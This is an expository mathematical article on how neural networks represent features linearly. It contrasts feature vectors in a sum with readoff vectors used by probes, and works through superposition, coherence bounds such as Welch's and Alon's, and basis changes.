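# Feature vectors and readoff vectors: two senses in which a neural network represents a feature linearly

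## Two meanings of "the network represents this feature linearly"

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. We write a(x) for the activation vector that an input x produces at a fixed layer and position, and d for the number of entries in it, which in language models ranges from several hundred to many thousands. Later layers compute only from these vectors, so the model can use a property of the text only if the vectors encode it in some form.

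A *feature* is a property of the input with a numerical value, f_i(x). The value is often just 1 or 0, such as 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it isn't. There is no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the last but warned against settling on a definition too early. The mathematics works with any of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, whether or not any network uses it.

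The tidiest arrangement would give each feature its own number in the list, that is, its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues report that some image networks contain neurons that respond to curves and to little else. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Older work on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words, had suggested a looser arrangement. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen", as if gender were a direction in the space. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the general claim that networks represent features linearly, as directions in the space of their activations.

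"The network represents this feature linearly" can mean that the activation vector is a sum with one term for each feature present, or that a simple measurement on the activation vector gives the feature's value. Researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to its activations rely on the first meaning, and researchers who fit a detector for a feature rely on the second, but both groups use the same words.

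### Sparsity and superposition

The two readings are worth separating mainly because there are so many features. A space of d dimensions has room for d directions at right angles to one another, so with d features or fewer, a network could give each one a direction that no other feature disturbs. But texts surely have more than a few thousand properties. The problem is manageable because any given text has only a handful of them. If m is the number of features and k is the largest number that are active (nonzero) on any one input, features are *sparse* when k is small compared with m. Elhage and colleagues instead measure sparsity as the probability that a feature is zero, but the theorems mostly use k.

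A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training a small network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were nonzero on every input, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

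Crowding feature vectors together causes errors, which are easy to compute for the pentagon. When five vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring vectors have a dot product of about 0.31, and the remaining pairs about −0.81. (The dot product of two lists multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.) If only one feature is active, with value 1, then measuring along its neighbour's vector gives 0.31 where the right answer is 0. The error that other active features add to a reading is called *interference*. The trained network reduces it by adding a constant to each reading and then applying a ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A constant of −0.31 would remove all the false readings in this example, but it would also cut the true reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi,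 Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same trade-off, in which the nonlinear decoder suppresses interference but also shrinks the genuine values.

Neurons that respond to several features often lead people to suspect superposition, but they do not establish it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can represent its features in perfectly orthogonal directions and still have such neurons, if those directions do not line up with the neurons.

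### The sum and the readoff

In the *linear-combination sense*, each feature i has a *feature vector* φ_i, a fixed list of d numbers, and the activation vector is

a(x) = f_1(x) φ_1 + f_2(x) φ_2 + … + f_m(x) φ_m.

With 0/1 features, the formula adds up the vectors of the active features. For a French text about a dog, the sum includes the French vector, the dog vector, and the vectors of any other active features. If we put the feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Φ, with d rows and m columns, and stack the feature values in a list f(x), the formula becomes a(x) = Φf(x). Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation this way. They stress that the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear. People usually also assume that the feature vectors are almost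 orthogonal (their pairwise dot products are all close to zero), but the formula does not require this.

In the *linear-readoff sense*, each feature i has a *readoff vector* r_i, and the dot product of r_i with the activation vector comes out close to the feature's value:

|r_i · a(x) − f_i(x)| < ε for every input x under consideration.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and calls such features "ε-linearly represented". It also allows the reading to include a constant. A neuron in the next layer computes a dot product plus a constant before its nonlinearity, so the definition means that one neuron could read the feature in one step. The definition places no condition on the rest of the activation vector. Any change to a(x) orthogonal to r_i leaves the reading of feature i unchanged, whether or not that change has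 anything to do with features.

So the sum restricts how the network writes features into the layer, and the readoff restricts how one may get them out again. Now suppose that a network satisfies both. Putting the sum into the readoff gives

r_i · a(x) = f_i(x) (r_i · φ_i) + the sum of f_j(x) (r_i · φ_j) over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal and the rest are interference. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the reading is r_i · φ_i, which must therefore be within ε of 1. If only some other feature j is active, the reading is r_i · φ_j, which must be within ε of 0. These dot products are the entries of RΦ, where R is the matrix whose rows are the readoff vectors, so every entry of RΦ is within ε of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. Hänni and colleagues state the condition in this form.

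The condition constrains the dot products between readoff vectors and feature vectors. It doesn't directly constrain the dot products of feature vectors with one another, and most consequences of having two senses follow from this.

The derivation needs inputs on which a feature is active alone. If two features always occurred together, the readings could be right on every input while RΦ was far from the identity, because no input would test the two entries separately. Conversely, entries within ε of the identity do not guarantee readings within ε, since the errors of several active features can add up. Entries within ε/k are enough when at most k features are active, each with value at most 1, because the total error is then at most ε. Garg and colleagues account for errors the same way in their proofs.

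In superposition, m is larger than d, so RΦ cannot exactly equal the identity matrix. The identity matrix has rank m, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. RΦ is also an m × m matrix, but its rank is at most d because it is a product of matrices that pass through only d dimensions. Some error must therefore remain, and the question is how small it can be.

### An example in two dimensions

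For example, two features in two dimensions could have feature vectors φ_1 = (1, 0) and φ_2 = (0.8, 0.6). These unit vectors have a dot product of 0.8, so they are about 37 degrees apart, which is far from orthogonal. They still have exact readoff vectors, r_1 = (1, −4/3) and r_2 = (0, 5/3). The table shows all four combinations of 0/1 features, including the result of measuring feature 1 with its own feature vector.

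| Active features | Activation vector | Reading with φ_1 | Reading with r_1 | Reading with r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| feature 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| both | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

The readoff vectors r_1 and r_2 give the exact value of each feature. Reading feature 1 with φ_1 gives 0.8 instead of 0 on an input that has only feature 2.

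The vector r_1 is orthogonal to φ_2, so feature 2 cannot affect the value read off for feature 1, and its length is set so that r_1 · φ_1 = 1. Being orthogonal to φ_2 puts r_1 about 53 degrees from φ_1. The two readoff vectors are about 143 degrees apart, even though the two feature vectors are close together. The readoff vectors are also longer than the feature vectors (5/3 against 1), so they magnify any noise in the activation vector along their direction. Garg and colleagues draw a similar picture with the features "cat" and "happy". The two feature vectors are not orthogonal, but the readoff vector for each feature is orthogonal to the feature vector for the other, and both features are recovered perfectly.

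This example has no superposition, since there are as many dimensions as features, and R is the inverse of Φ. A third feature would interfere with reading off the first two. To avoid this, its vector would need a dot product of zero with both r_1 and r_2, which is true only of the zero vector.

### Three grades of readability

Even within the linear-readoff sense, people mean different things when they say a feature can be read off. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three definitions for features with values 0 and 1. We can picture the activation vectors of many inputs as dots in a room, red if the feature is present and blue if it is absent, with a ruler lying in the direction of r_i. Each dot has a position along the ruler.

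A feature is *weakly* linearly represented if every red dot lies further along the ruler than every blue dot. A flat sheet, called a hyperplane, can then be set across the ruler to separate the red dots from the blue dots. This is the standard meaning of "linearly separable". The gap between the colours can be arbitrarily small, and the dots of each colour can be spread over any length.

Under the readoff definition given above, a feature is *ε-linearly* represented if every blue dot is within ε of the mark 0 and every red dot is within ε of the mark 1. When ε is below 1/2, the feature also meets the weak grade, because a sheet at the mark 1/2 separates the blue dots from the red ones.

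The *ReLU-linear* grade, which Hänni and colleagues trace to Anthropic's work on toy models, changes two things. First, every position below 0 counts as 0, so the blue dots can lie any distance below 0. Second, the squared errors, summed over all the features, only have to be small on average over the inputs. Each dot no longer has to be nearly right, so a few can be badly out of place.

In the table above, reading feature 1 along φ_1 passes the weak test but does badly on the ε test. The reading is 0 or 0.8 when the feature is absent and 1 or 1.8 when it is present, so a threshold at 0.9 sorts all four cases correctly. But even with the best choice of scaling and added constant, the largest error is 0.4. If feature 2 could also take the value 1.5, reading along φ_1 would fail the weak test too, because feature 2 alone would give a reading of 1.2, which is higher than the reading of 1 for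 feature 1 alone.

The ReLU-linear grade is easiest to understand with two features in a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. The activation is then f_1 − f_2. Applying a ReLU to it recovers feature 1, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers feature 2, unless both features are active, in which case they cancel to 0 and both readings are wrong. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or one in ten thousand inputs for p = 1%. Shi and colleagues show more generally that, for two sparse features in one dimension, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder explains approaches 100% as the features become sparser, while the best linear decoder stays at 50%.

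These features fail the weak test, linear separability, because an activation of 0 can mean that neither feature is active or that both are, and no threshold can tell those cases apart. So the three grades are not ordered by strength, since features can be ReLU-linear with a tiny average error and still not be linearly separable. This happens because the error is averaged. The ReLU alone could not cause it, since a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. Garg and colleagues point out that if a reading with a constant and an increasing activation function sorts every input correctly, then the plain dot product also does so with a suitable threshold. When the two features never occur together, both the ReLU reading and a simple threshold are perfect, but the best plain linear reading is still off by 1/4.

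When features are sparse, a small average error can make a decoder look better than it is, because always answering "absent" also gives a small error. In the one-dimensional example with p = 1%, that trivial answer has an expected squared error of 0.02, while the ReLU readings have an error of 0.0002. The ReLU decoder is a hundred times better, but its raw error is hard to interpret without this baseline. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the error by each feature's variance.

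Hänni and colleagues build their theory on the ε grade because a later layer can reliably compute with features that meet it, but may be unable to when the gap between the colours is arbitrarily thin. They say future results could overturn this choice.

### Where the distinction came from

Elhage and colleagues define linear representation by the sum, and list among its benefits that it makes features "linearly accessible". They reason that a typical layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can select a feature that the previous layer represents linearly. This is correct when the feature vectors are linearly independent, as in the two-dimensional example, because exact readoff vectors then always exist. When there are more features than dimensions, which is the superposition in the paper's title, the conclusion no longer follows without further assumptions.

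Their toy models could not have revealed the problem, because the network writes the features into the small layer with a matrix W and reads them back with the transpose of W, which makes each feature's readoff vector the same as its feature vector. One reason Elhage and colleagues give for this choice is that it avoids any ambiguity about which direction really corresponds to a feature. The choice is a reasonable way to keep an experiment simple, and training can arrange the vectors so that using the same vector for both roles does little damage. But a case like φ_1 and r_1 above, where the good readoff vector lies 53 degrees away from the feature vector, can never appear in these models.

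In 2024, Hänni and colleagues separated the two meanings. They write the sum and the readoff as two statements, with different letters for their vectors, and add in a footnote that almost orthogonal feature vectors can, in some cases, serve as their own readoffs. They had discussed the matter at more length in an appendix to the working notes that became the paper, where they took the sum for granted and argued that feature vectors can have good readoff vectors without being almost orthogonal. They called the difference between being almost orthogonal and being readable a plausible source of confusion.

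Garg and colleagues named the two senses, and later papers have started to use their terms. They call the sum *linear representation* and its vectors "representation vectors", and they call the readoff *linear accessibility* and its vectors "probe vectors". They quote the passage from Elhage and colleagues as an example of treating the two as equivalent, then prove that, for features already stored as a sum, requiring linear readoffs takes more dimensions than allowing any decoder.

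Other papers from 2026 make a similar distinction but use different tests for success. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) defines superposition by the approximate sum and states the ε condition for readoffs separately. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features in superposition "linear" or "non-linear" according to whether a linear decoder can recover them. It counts a feature as recovered well if the decoder explains nearly all of its variance, which is a test of average performance. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, keeps the term from Garg and colleagues but requires the readings to be correct only with high probability, whereas Garg and colleagues require them to be correct for every sparse input. Two papers can therefore both call a feature linearly accessible, disagree about how wide the layer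 has to be, and both be correct.

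## How many almost-orthogonal vectors fit in a space

How wide a layer has to be depends partly on plain geometry. If all the feature vectors have length 1, their *coherence* μ is the size of the largest dot product between any two of them:

μ = the maximum of |φ_i · φ_j| over all pairs with i ≠ j.

When the coherence μ is 0, all the vectors are orthogonal, and when it is 1, at least two of them lie along the same line. At μ = 0.1, every pair is between about 84 and 96 degrees apart. One pair that is far from orthogonal is enough to make the coherence high. The sign of the cosine doesn't matter, so two opposite vectors raise the coherence as much as two identical ones. The five vectors of the pentagon have a coherence of 0.81.

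Only d vectors fit in d dimensions at coherence 0, but allowing a small overlap makes room for more. In 1,024 dimensions, the vector whose entries all equal 1/32 has length 1, and its dot product with each of the 1,024 axes is 1/32, or about 0.03. Flipping the signs of half its entries gives a second such vector, orthogonal to the first. A full set of 1,024 comes from dividing the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s with orthogonal rows, by 32. Together with the axes, they make 2,048 vectors with a coherence of 1/32.

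### Choosing the signs at random

Random choice can produce far more than 2d almost-orthogonal vectors in d dimensions. A coin toss sets each entry of each vector to either +1/√d or −1/√d. Garg and colleagues use the standard proof that such vectors are almost orthogonal.

Every vector has length exactly 1, because each of its d entries has square 1/d. The dot product of two of these vectors is the sum of d entry-by-entry products, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d. The positive and negative products mostly cancel. The sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 when d = 4,096.

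Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, turns this into a statement about large deviations:

P(|φ_i · φ_j| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

That covers one pair, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. The chance that any pair at all reaches μ is therefore less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). To keep it below a chosen δ, solve for d:

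d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

For a million vectors with μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 200 and the second is 27.6 + 4.6 = 32.2, so about 6,450 dimensions are enough. With that many dimensions, a given pair fails with probability at most 2 in 10¹⁴. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the probability that any of them fails is at most about 1%, which is the δ we allowed.

The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. A trillion vectors need about 12,000 dimensions, less than twice as many as a million vectors need at the same coherence. Halving the coherence has a larger effect, multiplying the required dimensions by four. The LessWrong post *How much superposition is there* reports that ten trillion random vectors in 8,192 dimensions interfere with one another less than 100,000 do in 768. This is consistent with the formula. To prove that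 a suitable set exists, we only need a failure probability below 1, and setting it just below 1 gives a coherence of about √(4 ln m / d), which is 0.12 for the larger collection and 0.24 for the smaller.

At modest widths the guarantee is weak. With μ = 0.1 and d = 768, it gives only a handful of vectors, although the 768 axes are already orthogonal. It gives more vectors than there are axes only when d exceeds about 3,200. Many discussions of superposition instead cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a linear function can map any set of points into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, calculated that at μ = 0.1 the lemma guarantees no more vectors than there are axes until d is about 30,000. The lemma is more general than we need, because it holds for every arrangement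 of points, so the direct coin-tossing argument is better here.

### Limits from the other side

We can bound the number of vectors in even the best arrangement by giving each its own patch of the sphere and counting how many patches fit by area, but this bound is too loose to be of much use. For 768 dimensions, Luisto used this method to get a limit of about 10¹³⁴ vectors at μ = 0.1. The same method gives about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly orthogonal vectors, although the true maximum is 768.

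Counting independent directions works better. Put all the dot products into the m × m matrix G = ΦᵀΦ, which has 1s on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m, and at most d of them are nonzero because the vectors live in d dimensions. When d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d. But the squared eigenvalues of G also add up to the sum of its squared entries, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Putting the two together gives the *Welch bound*:

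μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For three vectors in the plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 1/2. The vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, meet this bound because each pair has a dot product of −1/2. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses them to store red, green and blue in two numbers. A dark red with red at 1/3 and no green or blue then gets the same activation vector as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue both at 2/3. Limiting each colour to at most two of the three primaries excludes the salmon pink and gives every remaining colour its own vector.

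Sets that meet the Welch bound are called *equiangular tight frames*. The proof shows that their dot products must all be the same size (equiangular) and that the nonzero eigenvalues must all be equal (tight), which means the vectors cover all directions evenly. Such sets exist only for some combinations of m and d. For five vectors in the plane, the Welch bound is 0.61, but the pentagon's 0.81 is the best possible, since five lines through a point can't all be more than 36 degrees apart. The bound can also be slightly too low when m is just above d. For d + 2 vectors, the Welch bound is about 1.41/d, and *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018) raises it to 3/(2d + 1), or about 1.5/d.

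Luisto also searched for good sets by computer. One method drew twice as many random vectors as needed and threw away the worst half. Another projected orthogonal vectors down from a larger space, and a third treated the vectors as particles that repel one another. The table compares the best coherence he found with the coherence the random-sign proof guarantees and the lowest the Welch bound allows.

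| Vectors | Dimensions | Guaranteed by random signs | Best found by Luisto | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.190 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 8,000 | 768 | 0.216 | 0.082 | 0.034 |
| 2,000 | 1,024 | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 8,000 | 1,024 | 0.187 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The searches easily beat the guarantee, but they don't establish the true limit. The Hadamard construction fits 2,048 vectors in 1,024 dimensions with a coherence of 0.031, which is more vectors and a lower coherence than in the third row.

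As m grows, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d. Below that level it is severe: at μ = 1/√(2d), fewer than 2d vectors fit. Above it, the bound puts no limit on m at all. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, supplied the missing limit, a lower bound on the rank of any matrix whose diagonal entries are much larger than the rest. In the form that matters here, an m × m matrix has 1s on its diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere, with μ between 1/√m and 1/2. Its rank is then at least

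c ln m / (μ² ln(1/μ)),

where c is a fixed positive constant. The rank of G is at most d, so d must be at least this large. Random signs need about 4 ln m / μ² dimensions, which means that no arrangement, however clever, can improve on coin-tossing by more than a factor of order ln(1/μ).

Alon's proof raises every entry of the matrix G to a power before applying the eigenvalue argument above. If a million vectors have coherence 0.1, for example, cubing every entry leaves the diagonal entries at 1 and shrinks the others to at most 0.001. By the eigenvalue argument, the new matrix has rank at least 500,000. Its rank is also limited by d. Each row of G is a combination of d basic rows, so each row of the cubed matrix is a combination of products of three basic rows, and there are only d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 such products. This number must be at least 500,000, so d must be at least 144, whereas the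 Welch bound alone only requires d to be at least 100.

A million vectors at coherence 0.1 need at least 144 dimensions, and about 5,530 are enough. The theorem doesn't narrow this wide gap because its constant is unspecified, but it does show how the required number of dimensions scales. It also doesn't require a symmetric matrix, so it applies to RΦ, where the readoff vectors differ from the feature vectors.

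### Feature vectors as their own readoffs

When feature vectors are almost orthogonal, the simplest readoff vector for feature i is φ_i itself. Since φ_i · φ_i = 1, the readoff includes the exact value of feature i, and the only error is interference from the other active features. If at most k features are active and none is larger than 1 in absolute value, that error is at most kμ. This bound holds for every input, even when all the interfering terms have the same sign.

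Most inputs produce much smaller errors. If the vectors are random and the active features are independent of how the vectors are arranged, each term is as likely to be positive as negative. The variances add up to k/d, so the typical error is √(k/d). With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.11.

The worst-case error at the same width is far larger. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the random-sign proof guarantees a coherence of at most about 0.125 (again with δ = 0.01), which allows an error of up to 6.3. Large errors can also occur with actual random vectors. Among a million of them, the 50 with the largest dot products with φ_i average about 0.064, so an input containing exactly those 50 features would give a reading of about 3.2 for feature i, even though it is absent.

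Even an error with a standard deviation of 0.11 causes some false positives, because there are so many features. Suppose a later layer treats any reading above 1/2 as "present". An absent feature passes that threshold when its error is more than about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, which happens about three times in a million. With nearly a million absent features, there are about three false positives per input, alongside the 50 features that are present.

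*Some costs of superposition*, another LessWrong post, tried to estimate how many features can be active at once. It took the typical interference from one active feature to be √(8 ln m / d), let it grow as √k, and asked for the total to stay below 1. This gives

k < d / (8 ln m),

or 37 active features for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. A commenter objected that √(8 ln m / d) is not the typical dot product between random vectors. That is 1/√d, which would change the limit to k < d. The objection is right about the typical size. The original formula also gives absurd results where superposition isn't needed: for 100 features in 100 dimensions it allows fewer than three to be active, although orthogonal vectors would allow all 100.

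But k < d is far too loose, because at k = d the typical error is 1, as large as the signal. A more useful requirement is that a threshold at 1/2 should make less than one mistake per input, on average, across all m features. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a mistake on any one feature by exp(−d/(8k)). Multiplying this by m and requiring the result to be below 1 gives k < d/(8 ln m), which is the post's original formula. The formula is therefore a sensible limit for random vectors, although the post's derivation is mistaken. The logarithm comes from the number of features that have to be read correctly, not from the typical interference between two of them.

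The informal note *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) draws the same contrast between a worst-case error that grows as k and a typical error that grows as √k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove rigorous versions for 0/1 features read by a dot product, a constant and a ReLU, where success means identifying exactly which features are active. Vectors with low coherence that cover the space almost evenly allow up to about d/ln m active features when the active set is random. If every possible active set has to work, the limit drops to about √(d/ln m) for random vectors and √d for equiangular tight frames.

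All the typical-case figures depend on errors cancelling, which they may not do in a trained network. Luisto measured the input embeddings of several language models, which are the vectors the models assign to tokens before any processing. Their average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was 0.06 for T5-small, 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT, while random vectors would average zero. These numbers don't measure interference directly, because token embeddings are not feature vectors and each one probably mixes many features, but they show that training can produce vectors that tend to point partly in the same direction. If feature vectors had an average dot product of 0.02, 50 active features would add about 1 to every reading, though a readoff vector different from φ_i could remove some of that shared error.

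### What sparsity pays for

People often say that a space holds exponentially many almost orthogonal vectors. For a fixed μ this is true. At μ = 0.1, the random construction doubles its number of vectors with every 277 extra dimensions. But a reading that has to be within ε on every input needs kμ to be at most ε, so the permitted coherence falls as more features become active. Substituting μ = ε/k into the random-sign formula gives

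d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

For a million features and an allowed error of 1/2, the formula gives 6,450 dimensions when five features are active. With 50 active, it gives about 645,000, which may be little better than giving each feature its own neuron. But 50 active features need only about 7,400 dimensions if they are chosen independently of the vectors and a threshold at 1/2 only has to classify all million features correctly on 99% of inputs.

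Sparsity also explains why this does not violate any limit on information. A list of a million independent yes-or-no answers takes a million bits to record. If at most 50 of the answers are "yes", about 782 bits are enough, because there are far fewer possible lists. Edmonds uses this kind of count to show that a layer storing one bit per neuron needs on the order of k log(m/k) neurons to record which k of m features are active, whatever method recovers them. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers can easily hold 782 bits, even if each number is stored very coarsely. The false alarms at that width therefore come from reading each feature with a single dot product along its own vector, not from a lack of space to record which features are active.

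## When one sense implies the other

If feature vectors are almost orthogonal, each can serve as its own readoff vector with an error of at most kμ. A sum of them therefore also satisfies the linear-readoff sense when few enough features are active. Without almost orthogonality, there is no guarantee that the features can be read off from the sum. For example, if φ_3 = φ_1 + φ_2, a text with features 1 and 2 has the same activation vector as a text with feature 3 alone, so no decoder, linear or not, can tell them apart.

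Exact readoffs don't guarantee that the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors either. Suppose two 0/1 features produce the activation vector (f_1, f_2, f_1f_2). The first two entries give exact readings of both features. But feature 1 alone gives (1, 0, 0), feature 2 alone gives (0, 1, 0), and both together give (1, 1, 1) instead of the sum, (1, 1, 0). We can restore the sum by counting "both active" as a third feature with its own vector. A repair like this is always possible, because we can call each entry of the remainder a new feature. The linear-combination sense is therefore a real constraint only if we restrict what counts as a feature, for example by requiring sparsity.

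Even when the activation vector is a sum and every feature is readable, the feature vectors don't have to be almost orthogonal. The two-dimensional example with vectors 37 degrees apart shows this. However, readable feature vectors might always be almost orthogonal in a suitable system of coordinates.

### Changing the basis

Multiply every activation vector by an invertible d × d matrix M, and multiply the weights that read from this layer by M⁻¹ on the right. The next layer receives exactly the same inputs as before. The feature vectors have become the columns of MΦ and the readoff vectors the rows of RM⁻¹, and

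(RM⁻¹)(MΦ) = RΦ.

Every dot product r_i · φ_j is unchanged, so the readings are too. But the dot products between feature vectors change from the entries of ΦᵀΦ to those of ΦᵀMᵀMΦ, which can be very different unless M is a rotation or a reflection.

The two-dimensional example is a case of this. The initial feature vectors are the two axes, which are their own readoff vectors, and M is the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). These columns are the new feature vectors, and the rows of M⁻¹, (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), are the readoff vectors found earlier.

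In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that feature vectors and readoff vectors are different types of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. They prove that no rule can turn a readoff vector into a nonzero feature vector consistently in every basis. In two dimensions, for example, the readoff vector (1, 0) reads off the first coordinate, so it stays the same if we double the second coordinate of every activation vector or add the first coordinate to the second. A feature vector (p, q) computed from the readoff vector alone would also have to stay the same. The doubling then requires q = 0 and the addition requires p = 0, so the feature vector must be zero.

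Such a rule requires choosing an inner product, which defines length and which vectors are perpendicular. Anyone who computes the cosine between a probe and a steering vector has chosen the ordinary dot product. Rotating the space or scaling it uniformly preserves cosines, but a general M does not.

This freedom exists in the attention layers of a language model. An attention layer computes how much one token should draw on another from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In the standard version, we can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the function the model computes, but the cosine between two keys can change a great deal. Yao and colleagues conclude that such cosines describe one particular set of weights, not the function the model computes. They add that the change doesn't affect the residual stream,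 the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

### A component that every feature shares

How far from orthogonal can readable feature vectors be? Garg and colleagues answer this with a construction. Take almost orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_m and two more unit vectors, a* and b*. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a* and b* be exactly orthogonal to each other and to all the c's. Then set

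φ_i = c_i + 3a* and r_i = c_i + 3b*.

Multiplying out gives r_i · φ_j = c_i · c_j, so the readings are exactly as good as if the c's were both the feature vectors and the readoff vectors, but the geometry is very different. Each feature vector and each readoff vector has length √10. Two feature vectors have a dot product of about 9, so the angle between them is about 26 degrees (cosine 0.9), and the same holds for two readoff vectors. But φ_i · r_i = 1, so the angle between a feature vector and its own readoff vector is about 84 degrees (cosine 0.1).

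With several features active, the activation vector is the sum of their c's plus a component along a* equal to three times the total of their values. This large shared component doesn't affect the readings, because the readoff vectors are orthogonal to a*. The 3b* in the readoff vectors has no effect either, because no activation vector has a component along b*, so we could drop it and read with c_i alone. In general, if the activations have no component along some direction, adding that direction to a readoff vector doesn't change the readings, so the readoff vector isn't unique.

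If we replace the multiplier 3 with a general λ, the two cosines are λ²/(1 + λ²) and 1/(1 + λ²), so a large enough λ brings them as close to 1 and 0 as we like. Garg and colleagues take all m + 2 vectors from a single almost orthogonal set. Each r_i · φ_j then contains extra small terms and can be as large as (1 + λ)²μ, which is 16μ for λ = 3. To keep the same guarantee, μ would have to be 16 times smaller, which by the random-sign formula would require 256 times as many dimensions. This increase comes from the way the proof picks its vectors. If we put a* and b* in dimensions of their own, as in the simplified version above, the crowding requires two extra dimensions.

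The weaker claim still holds in this example. Let M shrink the a* direction by a factor of 30 and leave orthogonal directions unchanged. The feature vectors become c_i + 0.1a*, and the cosine produced by their shared component falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The readoff vectors do not change, since they have no a* component. If M also stretches the b* direction by a factor of 30, the readoff vectors become c_i + 0.1b*, and the feature vectors do not change, since they have no b* component. In the new coordinates, each feature vector nearly coincides with its readoff vector, and different features are almost orthogonal.

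### Limits on length

An exact reading requires r_i · φ_i = 1. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine, so the cosine between a feature vector and its readoff is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. In this construction the cosine is 0.1, so the vectors have to be long, with lengths that multiply to 10.

Garg and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose no feature vector or readoff vector is longer than L. As the reading error ε goes to zero, the cosine between a feature vector φ_i and its readoff vector r_i must be at least 1/L², and the cosine between two feature vectors φ_i and φ_j can be at most √(1 − 1/L⁴). The second bound follows from the first because r_i must point partly along φ_i while being almost orthogonal to φ_j. The same upper bound applies to two readoff vectors.

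| Greatest length L | Least cosine of a feature vector with its readoff | Greatest cosine between two feature vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 3.16 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

At L = 1, the familiar picture holds: each feature has one direction, and all the directions are orthogonal. This picture is fragile, because letting the vectors be 10% longer allows two feature vectors to have a cosine as high as 0.56. A pair of features in a plane can reach that limit.

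Very long readoff vectors may be uncommon in real networks, because they amplify noise and training often penalizes large weights. These effects don't require the lengths to be 1, though, so they don't establish that feature vectors in a trained network are almost orthogonal.

### Many shared components

Hänni and colleagues disproved the weaker claim in the appendix to their 2024 working notes. Their example replaces the single shared vector a* with a large number of them. Divide the features into bundles. Give every bundle its own random unit vector u and every feature its own random unit vector w, and set

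φ = 3u + w, with readoff vector r = w.

As a loose example, a bundle might contain the breeds of dog, where u is the part all dogs share and w is the part specific to one breed. Two features in the same bundle have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and features in different bundles are almost orthogonal.

The readings still work. For a feature's own vector, w · (3u + w) = 1 + 3(w · u), where w · u is small. Any other feature, with vector 3u′ + w′, adds interference of 3(w · u′) + w · w′, which is at most 4μ if all the u's and w's together have coherence μ. With k active features, the error is at most 4kμ, which we can make as small as we like by adding dimensions.

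To make these vectors almost orthogonal, a change of basis would have to shrink all the u's while leaving the w's mostly intact. This is easy with 100 bundles in 4,096 dimensions, because the u's span only 100 dimensions, and flattening those would remove about 2% of a typical w's squared length. But when there are many more bundles than dimensions, both the u's and the w's point in every direction, so no change of basis can shrink the u's without also shrinking the w's.

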